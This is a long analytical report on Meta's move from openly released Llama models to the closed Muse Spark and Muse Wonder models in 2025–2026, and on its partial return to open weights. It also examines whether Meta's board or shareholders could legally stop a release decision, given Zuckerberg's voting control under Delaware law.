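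Open release made the problem easier to find, because anyone could download Maverick and see that it answered differently from the model on the leaderboard. With a closed model, outsiders could have tested only what Meta put behind its interface. Openness had helped Meta's reputation when Llama was strong, but now it let thousands of developers confirm that Llama had fallen behind.

### Behemoth

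Meta also announced a much larger third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but did not release it. Behemoth had almost 2 trillion weights and used 288 billion of them for each token. Meta said that Behemoth was still in training, but had already trained the two smaller models partly on its output.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training it but held it back because of poor results in internal tests. Meta has never published the weights.

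Behemoth is therefore poor evidence that Meta had decided to become less open. A company that keeps a model private to protect its business would normally use it or sell access to it, and Meta did neither. The simpler explanation is that Behemoth's abilities didn't justify the expense of running it. But its failure left Meta without a leading model just as Zuckerberg was reconsidering who should build the next one.

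### A new laboratory under Alexandr Wang

Zuckerberg reacted by hiring new leaders. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. As part of the deal, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Wang later told the podcaster David Senra that Zuckerberg led the negotiations and that they took only five or six weeks from the first phone call. 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) translates the interview into Chinese.

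At the end of June, Zuckerberg told employees that all of Meta's AI work would move into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang became chief AI officer and ran the unit with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Zuckerberg also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offering some of them very high pay.

Zuckerberg was almost certainly responsible for this change. LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was upset about Llama 4, "lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and then sidelined the whole generative AI group. Al-Dahle's group had built Llama 2, 3 and 4 and supported publishing them. The new leaders had not helped make that policy, and several came from companies that kept their best models closed.

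In July the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Wang and other senior members of the laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. It said that no decision had been made and that a change would need Zuckerberg's approval. Meta answered that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that it expected to train both open and closed models. Both accounts can be true, since Meta had always kept some models private but until then had published the weights of its best finished language models.

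### The letter of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, whereas other companies wanted to automate most valuable work. He said the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as widely as possible, but that it would create new safety problems and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

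Wang told Senra that he, Friedman and other colleagues helped write Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence and discussed it closely with him. So the new leaders contributed to the memo that qualified Meta's commitment to openness, although Wang did not say who proposed the sentence containing that qualification.

Many readers took the letter as a retreat from *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Zuckerberg had published a year earlier. On an investor call the day the letter came out, he denied that his thinking had changed much. He said Meta had never published everything and would keep sharing leading open models. He also gave two reasons for caution: superintelligence would bring new safety problems, and the largest models were becoming too big for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

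The second reason was commercial, and it was a bigger change from Zuckerberg's earlier position than the first. He had been saying since 2023 that superintelligence might be too dangerous to publish, but in 2024 he had played down the benefit to competitors, arguing that one release would not give away much of Meta's lead. DeepSeek showed how a competitor could gain when, in January 2025, it published several smaller models that it had made by training Llama and other open-weight models on answers from its R1 model.

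The letter prepared the public for a change of policy that Meta had either not yet decided on or not yet announced. In it, Zuckerberg did not withdraw any model or say which ones Meta would keep closed. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a model, code-named Avocado, that the company might keep closed and sell access to, and that Wang favoured closed models. Avocado was due in the spring of 2026, so it is very probably the model that became Muse Spark.

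### LeCun leaves

LeCun, who founded FAIR and was the best-known supporter of open release inside Meta, announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. He had worked at Meta for twelve years and had reported to Wang since the reorganisation.

LeCun's main complaint was scientific, and he did not say he was leaving because Meta was closing its models. He believes language models will never lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. He told the Financial Times that the people Meta had hired for MSL were completely committed to language models, and that it had become politically difficult for him to stay. He also called Wang inexperienced and said Wang did not know how research is done or what attracts researchers, although he conceded that Wang learned quickly.

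The timing also makes it unlikely that LeCun's departure caused the turn to closed models. The discussions about a closed model took place at least four months before he announced he was leaving. He had been a leading voice on the winning side of the argument over Llama 2, but by 2025 he had little influence on the company's main models. FAIR continued to publish research and specialised models, such as SAM 3, which picks out objects in images and video.

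### Muse Spark, April 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) called it a bellwether for the billions of dollars Zuckerberg had spent on the new unit. People could use the model for free on Meta's website and in its AI app, and selected developers could connect their software to it through a private trial. Nobody outside Meta could download the weights.

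The new model shared little with Llama. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months spent rebuilding the methods and software for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Meta tested the new methods on a series of small models and calculated that they reached a given level of ability with less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 4 Maverick had needed. A competitor could learn something about this valuable improvement by studying the model's weights, though not the full training method.

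Meta gave no reason in this launch post for withholding the weights. It did not claim that Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish, and reported that the model was within safe limits in every category of severe risk it measured, given how people would use it. But some of the model's protection against misuse came from filters outside the weights, so Meta would have needed further safety work before it could publish the model responsibly. This would explain a delay better than a decision to remain closed.

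Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the launch "a pivot from the company's prior open-source strategy", and *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also used the word "pivot". But Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's social network Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, noted at the time that Axios had also reported plans for open versions. Meta itself said only that it hoped to open-source future versions, and gave no date.

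This was still a reversal for the company's flagship model. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, 3 and 4 on launch day, and developers had come to plan on it. Now they could not run Meta's newest model themselves, and most could not buy access to it either. Meta had not turned against open weights altogether, since it promised future open versions, but developers could not know whether those would be nearly as good as the closed ones.

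Meta also had less to lose from closing Muse Spark than it would have in 2024, because Llama had become less popular and fewer developers would be angry. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. Those uses mattered most to professional developers.

### What changed when Meta began selling access

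Zuckerberg's main commercial argument in July 2024 was that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not sell access to them. In July 2026 Meta began selling access. It released an improved model, Muse Spark 1.1, and opened a paid interface, Meta Model API, to developers in the United States. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) presented the API as a response to developers who had been asking since April for a way to build with Muse Spark.

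Meta charged $1.25 for every million tokens a customer sent to Muse Spark 1.1 and $4.25 for every million the model produced, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article. A business that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million in return would pay $2,100. Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune reported. He needed a selling point, because the model still trailed both companies' best models on at least one coding test.

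Publishing the weights of such a model could now reduce Meta's sales, a risk that Zuckerberg had associated in 2024 with companies like OpenAI. A cloud company that downloads the weights does not have to recover the cost of training, so it can charge less for the same answers.

The change was less sudden than it looks. A filing in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* revealed in 2025 that Meta was already receiving a share of the revenue of some companies that hosted Llama. Meta still made most of its money from advertising, so the 2024 argument had become weaker but still distinguished it from its main rivals.

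Meta was also turning the model into a consumer product. Wang told Senra that a team of fewer than 200 people began building a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, in February 2026 and had a prototype within two weeks. The team spent another seven months making it reliable. Meta launched the agent as Muse, and 虎嗅网 reported that it had millions of users by October. Zuckerberg had warned Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that publishing a model would be a harder economic choice if the model itself became the product. Meta had largely reached that point now that it had a paid interface and a popular agent.

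The timing supports a commercial explanation for the closed launch in April. Meta opened its private developer trial on the same day, so it was probably already planning to sell access. No one at Meta has confirmed that this was why it withheld the weights.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness in August 2026

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", now that MSL was up and running. By writing "resume", he conceded that Meta had stopped, and his explanation suggests that it had stopped because it was rebuilding its AI organisation. The rebuilding may account for the shortage of new models between April 2025 and April 2026, but it does not explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed once the model was finished.

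Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay is that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people disagree about what is good and any system would have to favour some values over others. He concludes that safety must come from many people and institutions having powerful AI and using it to check one another. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today.

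He applies the same reasoning to computer security. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own systems first. He repeats his 2024 point about many people checking open systems for faults, and cites a recent security incident in which Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, relied on open models to fix vulnerabilities. He is less confident about biological and chemical weapons, where he favours controlling physical materials and says Meta should adjust its approach if harmful examples begin to appear.

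The lawyer example assumes that the two sides can cancel each other out. That is plausible in a courtroom, where both sides follow the same rules and a judge decides, but less so for a weapon that is easier to use than to defend against. If someone has help making a dangerous virus, giving their neighbour the same help won't stop them unless vaccines and treatments can arrive in time. Zuckerberg acknowledges some of this when he calls for faster approval of new treatments, but he gives no reason to expect that defences will be ready before the capable models are public.

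Zuckerberg mostly wants to distribute access to personal agents, which doesn't require open weights. Meta can provide the agents free to billions of people while keeping the weights on its own servers, where it can still change the agents, restrict them or turn them off. Open weights would spread control as well as access, so his concern about concentrated power seems to call for publishing the best models, but he promised to publish only "some".

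Zuckerberg came closest to addressing this when he said the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He made a similar point on the *Sources* podcast, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasted those remarks with Meta's decision to keep its best model proprietary. The contrast is real but limited, because his warning was about models that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and the public can use Meta's closed models.

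### American leadership and Meta's own interests

The essay also presents open models as a matter of national interest. Zuckerberg expects open source AI to make up a large share of the AI the world uses, and he wants America and its allies to lead it. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models and says the United States should improve its own by removing legal obstacles. In particular, he wants American developers to have more freedom over training data and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

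These proposals would help Meta directly. Looser rules on training data could save it a lot of money in the copyright cases over Llama. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was distilling models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba to train Avocado. Zuckerberg may believe that American leadership requires these changes, but he would have reason to ask for them even if he did not.

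His view of competition had also changed. In 2024 he had used the speed of competition as a reason to publish, but in the essay he wrote that innovations are copied within months and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, a company has a strong reason to keep its newest model closed for at least two months and publish it once it has something better.

Customers also had reasons to want open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed Meta's return to the rising cost of running AI and to large companies that wanted control over the models they used. Meta had started selling access to its models late, and they were not clearly the best, but it could attract some of these customers with open weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer for their leading models.

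### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. The model has 30 billion weights, and Kitson describes it as derived from Muse Spark. Meta published it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model as long as they keep certain notices. The licence doesn't limit the size of the user's company or ban any purposes. These are the most generous terms Meta has offered for a main language model, and they resolve the Open Source Initiative's earlier complaint about Llama's licence. The licence alone does not meet the Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI.

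Wang promised at the time that an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then less than a week old, would follow. It came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. It can process up to a million tokens at once, along with images, audio and video. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model received extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own. The company also reported that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, and promised a full evaluation report.

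Few people can run a model of this size at home. Its weights would take about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Meta demonstrated the model on two linked units of Apple's most powerful desktop computer, which together have about one terabyte of memory, so a user with that equipment would need a compressed version. Most users will probably rent the model from one of the cloud companies that offer it, as they did with the largest Llama 3.1 model.

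Muse Spark Open has a new licence, the Muse Model License, which is more restrictive than Apache 2.0. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes its main terms. Developers may adapt the model or include it in their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits use in the military and critical infrastructure. Users must also accept the terms on Hugging Face before downloading the weights there, according to Mixpeek, a data-search software company.

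Llama's 700-million-user clause left almost every cloud company free to host the model, but the $20 million rule for Muse Spark Open applies to companies that sell access to it, as Meta itself now does. A bank with billions in revenue can use Muse Spark Open inside its own software for free, while a fairly small hosting company has to negotiate with Meta, which can ask for a share of the income or, presumably, refuse. This is strong evidence that Meta was worried about being undercut. The rule let it publish the weights while limiting that risk.

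The partial exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act is another possible motive. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) presents the exemption as a reward for exactly the split that Meta chose. This motive fits Glimmer well but Muse Spark Open poorly, because the European Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open source if it makes some commercial users obtain separate permission. Saving on paperwork is also a small benefit compared with the cost of training the model.

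### How far the open models trail Meta's best

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). They are designed to run personal and professional agents. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta claimed to have matched ChatGPT and Claude but had not said whether it would publish the weights. Within days, Wang responded that Meta does not generally open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson, citing Bloomberg.

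The table shows what Meta did with each main model from Llama 4 onwards. The dates for the intermediate versions of Muse Spark come from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

| Model | Date | Weights | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Public | Download under Meta's Llama licence |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced 5 April 2025 | Never published | Not available |
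| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Meta's apps; private developer trial |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed | Meta's apps; paid interface |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at first | Open version followed in October |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Public | Download under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed | Paid interface |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Meta's own services |
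| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Public | Download under the Muse Model License |

Meta released the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 only ten weeks after the model first came out. By then it had also released Wonder and one newer version of Muse Spark. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming framework, says the open model has the same base model as version 1.3. The two therefore share the same pretraining and differ in their later training, some of which a skilled outside team could do itself.

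The gap in ability between Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder is harder to judge because, Kitson wrote, Meta had released no performance figures for Wonder. Riley reported mixed results from Meta's comparison of Muse Spark Open with other open-weight models. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, about twice the scores of the leading American alternatives, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab (31.1) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). It also beat every listed rival on a test of choosing and using software tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese models, the best of which, Kimi K3, scored 85.

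These scores suggest that Meta gave up little by publishing Muse Spark 1.2. Customers who wanted a strong open model for coding could already download a better one from China. Keeping Muse Spark 1.2 closed would not have made them pay Meta, but publishing it gave them a reason to choose an American model and perhaps to buy access to Wonder later. The same facts support Zuckerberg's argument about American leadership. Wang told Bloomberg that he expected open models to dominate and wanted the centre of their development to stay in the United States. Meta had both commercial and national reasons to publish, and the October release is not enough to tell which mattered more.

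Safety is a less convincing explanation for the whole sequence. In October 2026, only fifteen months after Zuckerberg warned that Meta would need to be careful, the company published a model far more capable than any Llama. He could reply that Meta was careful, since it added safety training and tested the model against its framework. Wang also gave security as a reason for keeping Wonder closed, but he mentioned no specific danger, and Meta has not published a finding that Wonder would be unsafe to release.

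The return to open weights was therefore partial. From 2023 to early 2025, Meta published the best language models it was ready to release. Since April 2026, it has kept its newest and strongest models closed and published smaller or slightly older ones under terms that protect its sales. Muse Spark 1.2 was closed for ten weeks before Meta published its weights. Even with the releases of Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, Meta has not returned to its earlier policy of publishing its best model.

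### Who made the decisions in 2025 and 2026?

Zuckerberg's responsibility is clearest for the change of leadership. He led the negotiations with Scale, put Wang in charge and dismantled the arrangement that had produced Llama. He signed the July 2025 letter and the August 2026 essay, so it is fairly clear that he personally approved their language.

LeCun has given an account of the Llama 2 decision, but nobody who was present has publicly described the decision to launch Muse Spark as a closed model. The New York Times reported who discussed the idea in 2025 and that Zuckerberg would have to approve it, and Bloomberg reported that Wang favoured closed models. One can reasonably infer that Wang recommended the change and Zuckerberg agreed, but Wang may equally have carried out a plan that Zuckerberg already had. Zuckerberg publicly questioned the value of publishing the largest models only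 a month after Wang's appointment.

Wang's explanation is the only source for the October decision to keep Wonder closed. He described Meta's general practice and did not say who made the decision. He has considerable authority within MSL, where more than two hundred researchers report directly to him.

Zuckerberg was more open in the essay about his own power over such decisions. He wrote that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have "extensive authority over model releases", and that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He promised the independent directors a role in future releases. Wang's team had earlier put its conclusions about the promise of personal agents into a memo for the board, according to 虎嗅网, but there is no public sign that the directors voted on whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark.

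## What could Meta's board or shareholders have done to stop a release decision?

Suppose Zuckerberg wants to publish the weights of a new model, but seven of Meta's twelve directors think it is too dangerous. The seven can legally forbid the release and dismiss him as chief executive if he goes ahead anyway. But he can use his votes to replace them, probably within a few weeks, and the new directors can allow the release. Shareholders who side with the seven have even less power, because they can't pass a resolution without his votes and judges very rarely overrule a company's decision about a product.

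### What seven directors could do

Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business. Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), the charter Meta adopted under its old name, contains the same rule. The chief executive works for the board, even if he is also the controlling shareholder. Under Facebook's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2019), he runs the business "subject to the control of the Board".

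The company has since amended both documents, apparently without changing this chain of command. Meta (2021) revised them to reflect its new name. The bylaw changes Meta announced in September 2024 mostly concern how shareholders nominate directors and how shareholder meetings run.

The seven could act within a day or two. Under the 2019 bylaws, the lead independent director, who represents the outside directors, may call a board meeting on 24 hours' notice by telephone or email. Robert Kimmitt held this role in 2026. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he can also put items on the agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. Zuckerberg would chair the meeting but have only one of the twelve votes. The seven could pass a resolution that forbids anyone at Meta to publish the weights or requires a board vote before every future release.

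If Zuckerberg refused to comply, the board could dismiss him as chief executive and appoint someone else to run the company. It may remove any officer at any time, with or without a reason. It could also choose another chairman. But he would keep all his shares, and the board could not remove him as a director, because directors cannot remove one another.

### How quickly Zuckerberg could replace them

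In Delaware, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove directors without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms. Meta's directors don't, as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes, so Zuckerberg can change the board in any of these ways:

| Route | How it works | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent | Zuckerberg signs a document that removes directors and appoints others | None under the bylaws; federal rules generally require 20 days' notice |
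| Special meeting | The chair, chief executive, president or a majority of the board calls a shareholder meeting | 10 days' notice |
| Annual meeting | Zuckerberg nominates rival candidates and votes for them | Once a year, usually in late May |

Written consent is the most useful option for Zuckerberg. Under the 2019 bylaws, shareholders with enough votes to approve an action at a meeting can instead approve it by delivering a signed document to the company, without a meeting or advance notice. Zuckerberg approved the Class C plan this way in October 2026. He could not call a special meeting himself if the board had already removed him as chief executive and chairman.

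The seven directors might hold up a release for several weeks, but probably not much longer. Federal securities rules require a listed company to notify its other shareholders at least 20 days before a written consent takes effect. The company has to send this notice, so hostile directors could delay it. They might also use the bylaws to set a date up to ten days ahead for deciding which shareholders could sign. If the two sides disagreed about who the directors were, the Court of Chancery could decide in a fast-track case, and would probably order Meta to do nothing drastic in the meantime.

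The directors might also try to end Zuckerberg's voting majority before he could use it. Under the 2012 charter, the board may issue up to 100 million preferred shares and decide how many votes each carries. But Nasdaq restricts new shares that weaken existing shareholders' votes, and a court would look very critically at a board that issued shares for this purpose. In 2018 the directors of the broadcaster CBS voted to dilute its controlling shareholder, Shari Redstone's family company. A judge declined to stop Redstone from intervening, and the two sides settled before CBS issued the shares.

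Alternatively, the seven could sue Zuckerberg for removing them. A 2024 ruling about Sears Hometown, an American retailer, suggests how they would fare. Its controlling shareholder, Edward Lampert, had removed two directors and rewritten the bylaws to block a liquidation that he thought would waste the company's money. The judge held that a controlling shareholder who uses his votes like this must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. He upheld Lampert's intervention because Lampert had sincerely and reasonably believed that he was preventing harm. Zuckerberg has publicly defended open release for years, so he could probably show that he sincerely believed it was good for Meta. Whether that belief was reasonable would depend on what the seven had told him about the model.

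Three of Meta's directors have some protection against removal. After its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook, the FTC (2019) explained that shareholders would need two-thirds of the votes to remove members of the board's privacy committee for work they had done there in good faith. Zuckerberg has only about 61%. The resulting charter amendment, set out in a shareholder notice copied in the blog post *I own a couple of non-voting shares in facebook* (2020), also forbids him to remove a member on a pretext. Zuckerberg's own trusts and companies approved the amendment by written consent. In 2026 the three directors on the combined audit and privacy committee were Nancy Killefer, Peggy Alford and John Arnold.

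This protection covers privacy work, so it would seldom help in a dispute over releasing model weights. It might apply if, for example, a committee member objected that a model could reveal personal data from its training text. Even then, Zuckerberg could remove enough of the other nine directors to win a vote.

The outcome would be different if the directors wanted to publish a model and Zuckerberg wanted to keep it closed. If they dismissed him and the new chief executive put the weights online the same day, Zuckerberg could then replace the directors, but he could not get the weights back. With the staff's cooperation, a board majority could therefore force a release that Zuckerberg opposed, but it could only postpone one that he wanted.

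Publicity may be the directors' most effective way to put pressure on Zuckerberg. If a director resigns over a disagreement about Meta's operations or policies, the company must disclose the circumstances within four business days. Seven resignations over the safety of one model would alarm employees and regulators, and Zuckerberg might back down to prevent the resignations even though he could win any vote.

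### Why a court would probably not intervene

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own. Zuckerberg owes both duties as a director and as chief executive.

When shareholders challenge an ordinary business decision, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. To overcome this presumption, the shareholders need evidence of something like a conflict of interest or gross negligence. Otherwise the judge will uphold the decision as long as it had some rational business purpose, even if it turned out badly. The rule exists because judges have no special skill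 at running companies, and because directors who could lose a lawsuit over every failed product would avoid worthwhile risks.

This rule fits decisions about a model's weights well. Zuckerberg made a commercial case for publishing Llama in 2024, and Meta could have defended keeping Muse Spark closed by arguing that it planned to sell access. A judge could doubt both arguments and still uphold both decisions. The rule would also protect the seven directors if other shareholders sued them for blocking a profitable release.

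Shareholders who proved that the directors had been careless would probably still recover no damages from them. Facebook's charter protects directors from personal liability as far as Delaware law allows, and that protection covers careless decisions but not disloyalty or bad faith.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. They must show that the directors made no real effort to monitor an important legal risk, or knew that the company was breaking the law and did nothing. Judges have been reluctant to extend these claims to bad business risks. If directors knew that releasing a model violated a statute or a regulator's order, shareholders would have a much better case than if the release was legal but unwise.

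As a shareholder, Zuckerberg may normally vote in his own interest, but he owes duties to the other shareholders when he exercises control over the company. Judges are strictest about transactions that give him something the other shareholders do not get, and may then ask whether both the terms and the negotiations were entirely fair. Meta does not pay him extra when it publishes a model, and any resulting change in the share price affects each of his shares as much as anyone else's, so a conflict of interest would be hard to prove.

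### The privacy suit and McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

In the most serious recent case against Meta's directors, shareholders alleged that Zuckerberg and other directors and executives had let Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The shareholders sued on the company's behalf in 2018, soon after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. They later claimed that the directors had also overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

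The case took seven years to reach trial. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), some of the shareholders first had to win a separate trial to see the company's records, which eventually ran to 33,888 pages. In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss the main claims. The shareholders' lawyers then questioned 26 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, and four attempts at mediation failed.

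The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the next morning the parties agreed to settle. Meta itself would receive $190 million, less legal fees, because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Meta also agreed to adopt a code of conduct for directors and to end Zuckerberg's authority to decide whether directors had conflicts of interest. The court set a hearing for April 2026 on whether to approve the settlement.

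Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the directors had breached their duties. But Zuckerberg's votes had not allowed him to avoid the case, and he gave up a small part of his authority to end it. Delay is the bigger problem for anyone worried about open weights, because people could have been using the weights from a harmful release for years before a court awarded damages.

James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, tried a broader argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Most of Meta's shareholders also own shares in many other companies, often through index funds. McRitchie argued that if Meta raised its profits in ways that damaged the wider economy, these investors could lose more on their other shares than they gained on Meta, and that the directors had a duty to consider this. Zuckerberg's wealth was concentrated in Meta, so he had much less reason to care about losses elsewhere.

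Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, and have no duty to protect the value of their other investments. McRitchie's rule would also have been hard to follow, because shareholders own different mixes of companies and a decision that helped one portfolio could hurt another.

The ruling matters for open weights because much of any harm would fall on people outside the company. If criminals used a published model to attack banks, a pension fund with shares in both Meta and the banks might lose money overall, but it could not sue Meta's directors for ignoring its losses on the banks. The directors may still consider such attacks if they could hurt Meta, for example by leading to new regulation. That risk would give the seven a sound legal reason to block a dangerous release, but other shareholders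 could not compel them to.

### The non-voting shares of 2016 and Delaware's new law

Shareholders came closest to stopping Zuckerberg in a dispute over his voting control. In April 2016 Facebook proposed issuing two non-voting Class C shares for every share investors held. A few months earlier Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and the new shares would let him do this and keep control. A special committee of three directors, including Andreessen, negotiated the terms. Zuckerberg's votes then carried the plan at the annual meeting in June.

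Class A shareholders sued, complaining that the committee had bargained weakly. It had not gotten them any payment or the right to elect even one director without Zuckerberg's votes. Court filings also revealed that Andreessen had texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations, coaching him on how to win over the other committee members.

Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his giving without the plan. The timing suggests the lawsuit also influenced him.

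A later suit over the abandoned plan clarified when shareholders may sue on a company's behalf. A union benefit fund wanted the directors to repay Facebook the more than $20 million it had spent defending the plan and the almost $69 million it had paid to the Class A shareholders' lawyers. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the fund should first have asked the board to bring the claim, because the fund had not shown that at least half of the directors were unable to judge the request impartially. Shareholders who wanted Meta's directors to compensate the company for a disastrous release would normally face the same obstacle.

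Delaware made suits against controlling shareholders harder to win when it passed Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, less than two months after news that Meta was considering a move to another state. Previously, a deal that gave a controlling shareholder a special benefit was protected by the business judgment rule only with approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. Now either approval can be enough, unless the deal takes the company private.

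The new law also strengthens the presumption that a director is impartial if the board has found that director independent under stock exchange rules. Shareholders need substantial and specific facts to rebut this presumption. Controlling shareholders are not liable under the law for damages for breaching the duty of care. Shareholders who want to inspect a company's records before suing can usually get formal documents such as board minutes, but emails are harder to get.

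These changes help explain why the 2026 Class C plan did not go to a vote of the other shareholders. The special committee's approval may now be enough to protect the plan in court. The presumption of impartiality could make it harder for shareholders to use Tony Xu's friendship with Zuckerberg as evidence against the committee. The shareholders who sued over the plan will test how strong these protections are.

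Senate Bill 21 matters less for model releases, because the business judgment rule already protected most of them. It would matter if Zuckerberg removed the seven directors and the release then went badly. Under the Sears Hometown ruling, other shareholders might have won damages by proving gross negligence, but under the bill they would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

Independent directors had some leverage over the share plans because Zuckerberg needed their approval to defend the plans in court. He had no similar legal reason to seek their approval when Meta published Llama or kept Muse Spark closed.

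### What outside shareholders voted for

Shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at Meta's annual meeting, but these are usually requests that the board can refuse even if they pass. None of the ten shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot asked Meta to publish or withhold a model's weights.

Shareholders have repeatedly asked Meta to end its dual-class structure. One proposal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, posted on the website of the investor network PRI, suggested phasing out Class B's extra votes within seven years. From 2023 to 2025, such proposals won roughly a quarter of the votes cast. In 2026 the figure was 26.5%, according to the newsletter *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg could block the change even if a proposal passed. Under the 2012 charter, any amendment to the rights of the two share classes needs a separate majority of Class B shares, and he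 controls nearly all of them.

In *Become Public Benefit Corporation*, ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, asked Facebook to become a public benefit corporation if Zuckerberg first gave up enough votes for other shareholders to hold at least 60%. Directors of such a company must consider the people its business affects, so they could not ignore harm to others, which Laster later ruled that directors of ordinary corporations have no duty to prevent. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to consider those people, and Zuckerberg would still have chosen the directors if he had kept his majority.

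Proposals on AI won less support. In 2024, a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital asking Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation won about 17% of the votes cast. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2025 summary* notes that AI data use was on the ballot that year. It was on the ballot again in 2026, when a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees that use won 10.2% and one for an assessment of how the company's chatbots affect data protection won 6.6%.

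These totals include Zuckerberg's votes, which obscure how the other shareholders voted. If he casts 61% of the votes against a proposal and it wins 27%, it has the support of 27 of the remaining 39 percentage points, or 69% of the other shareholders' votes. In general, if a proposal wins a share *s* of the votes cast and Zuckerberg casts a share *z* against it, its support among the other shareholders' votes is *s* / (1 − *z*).

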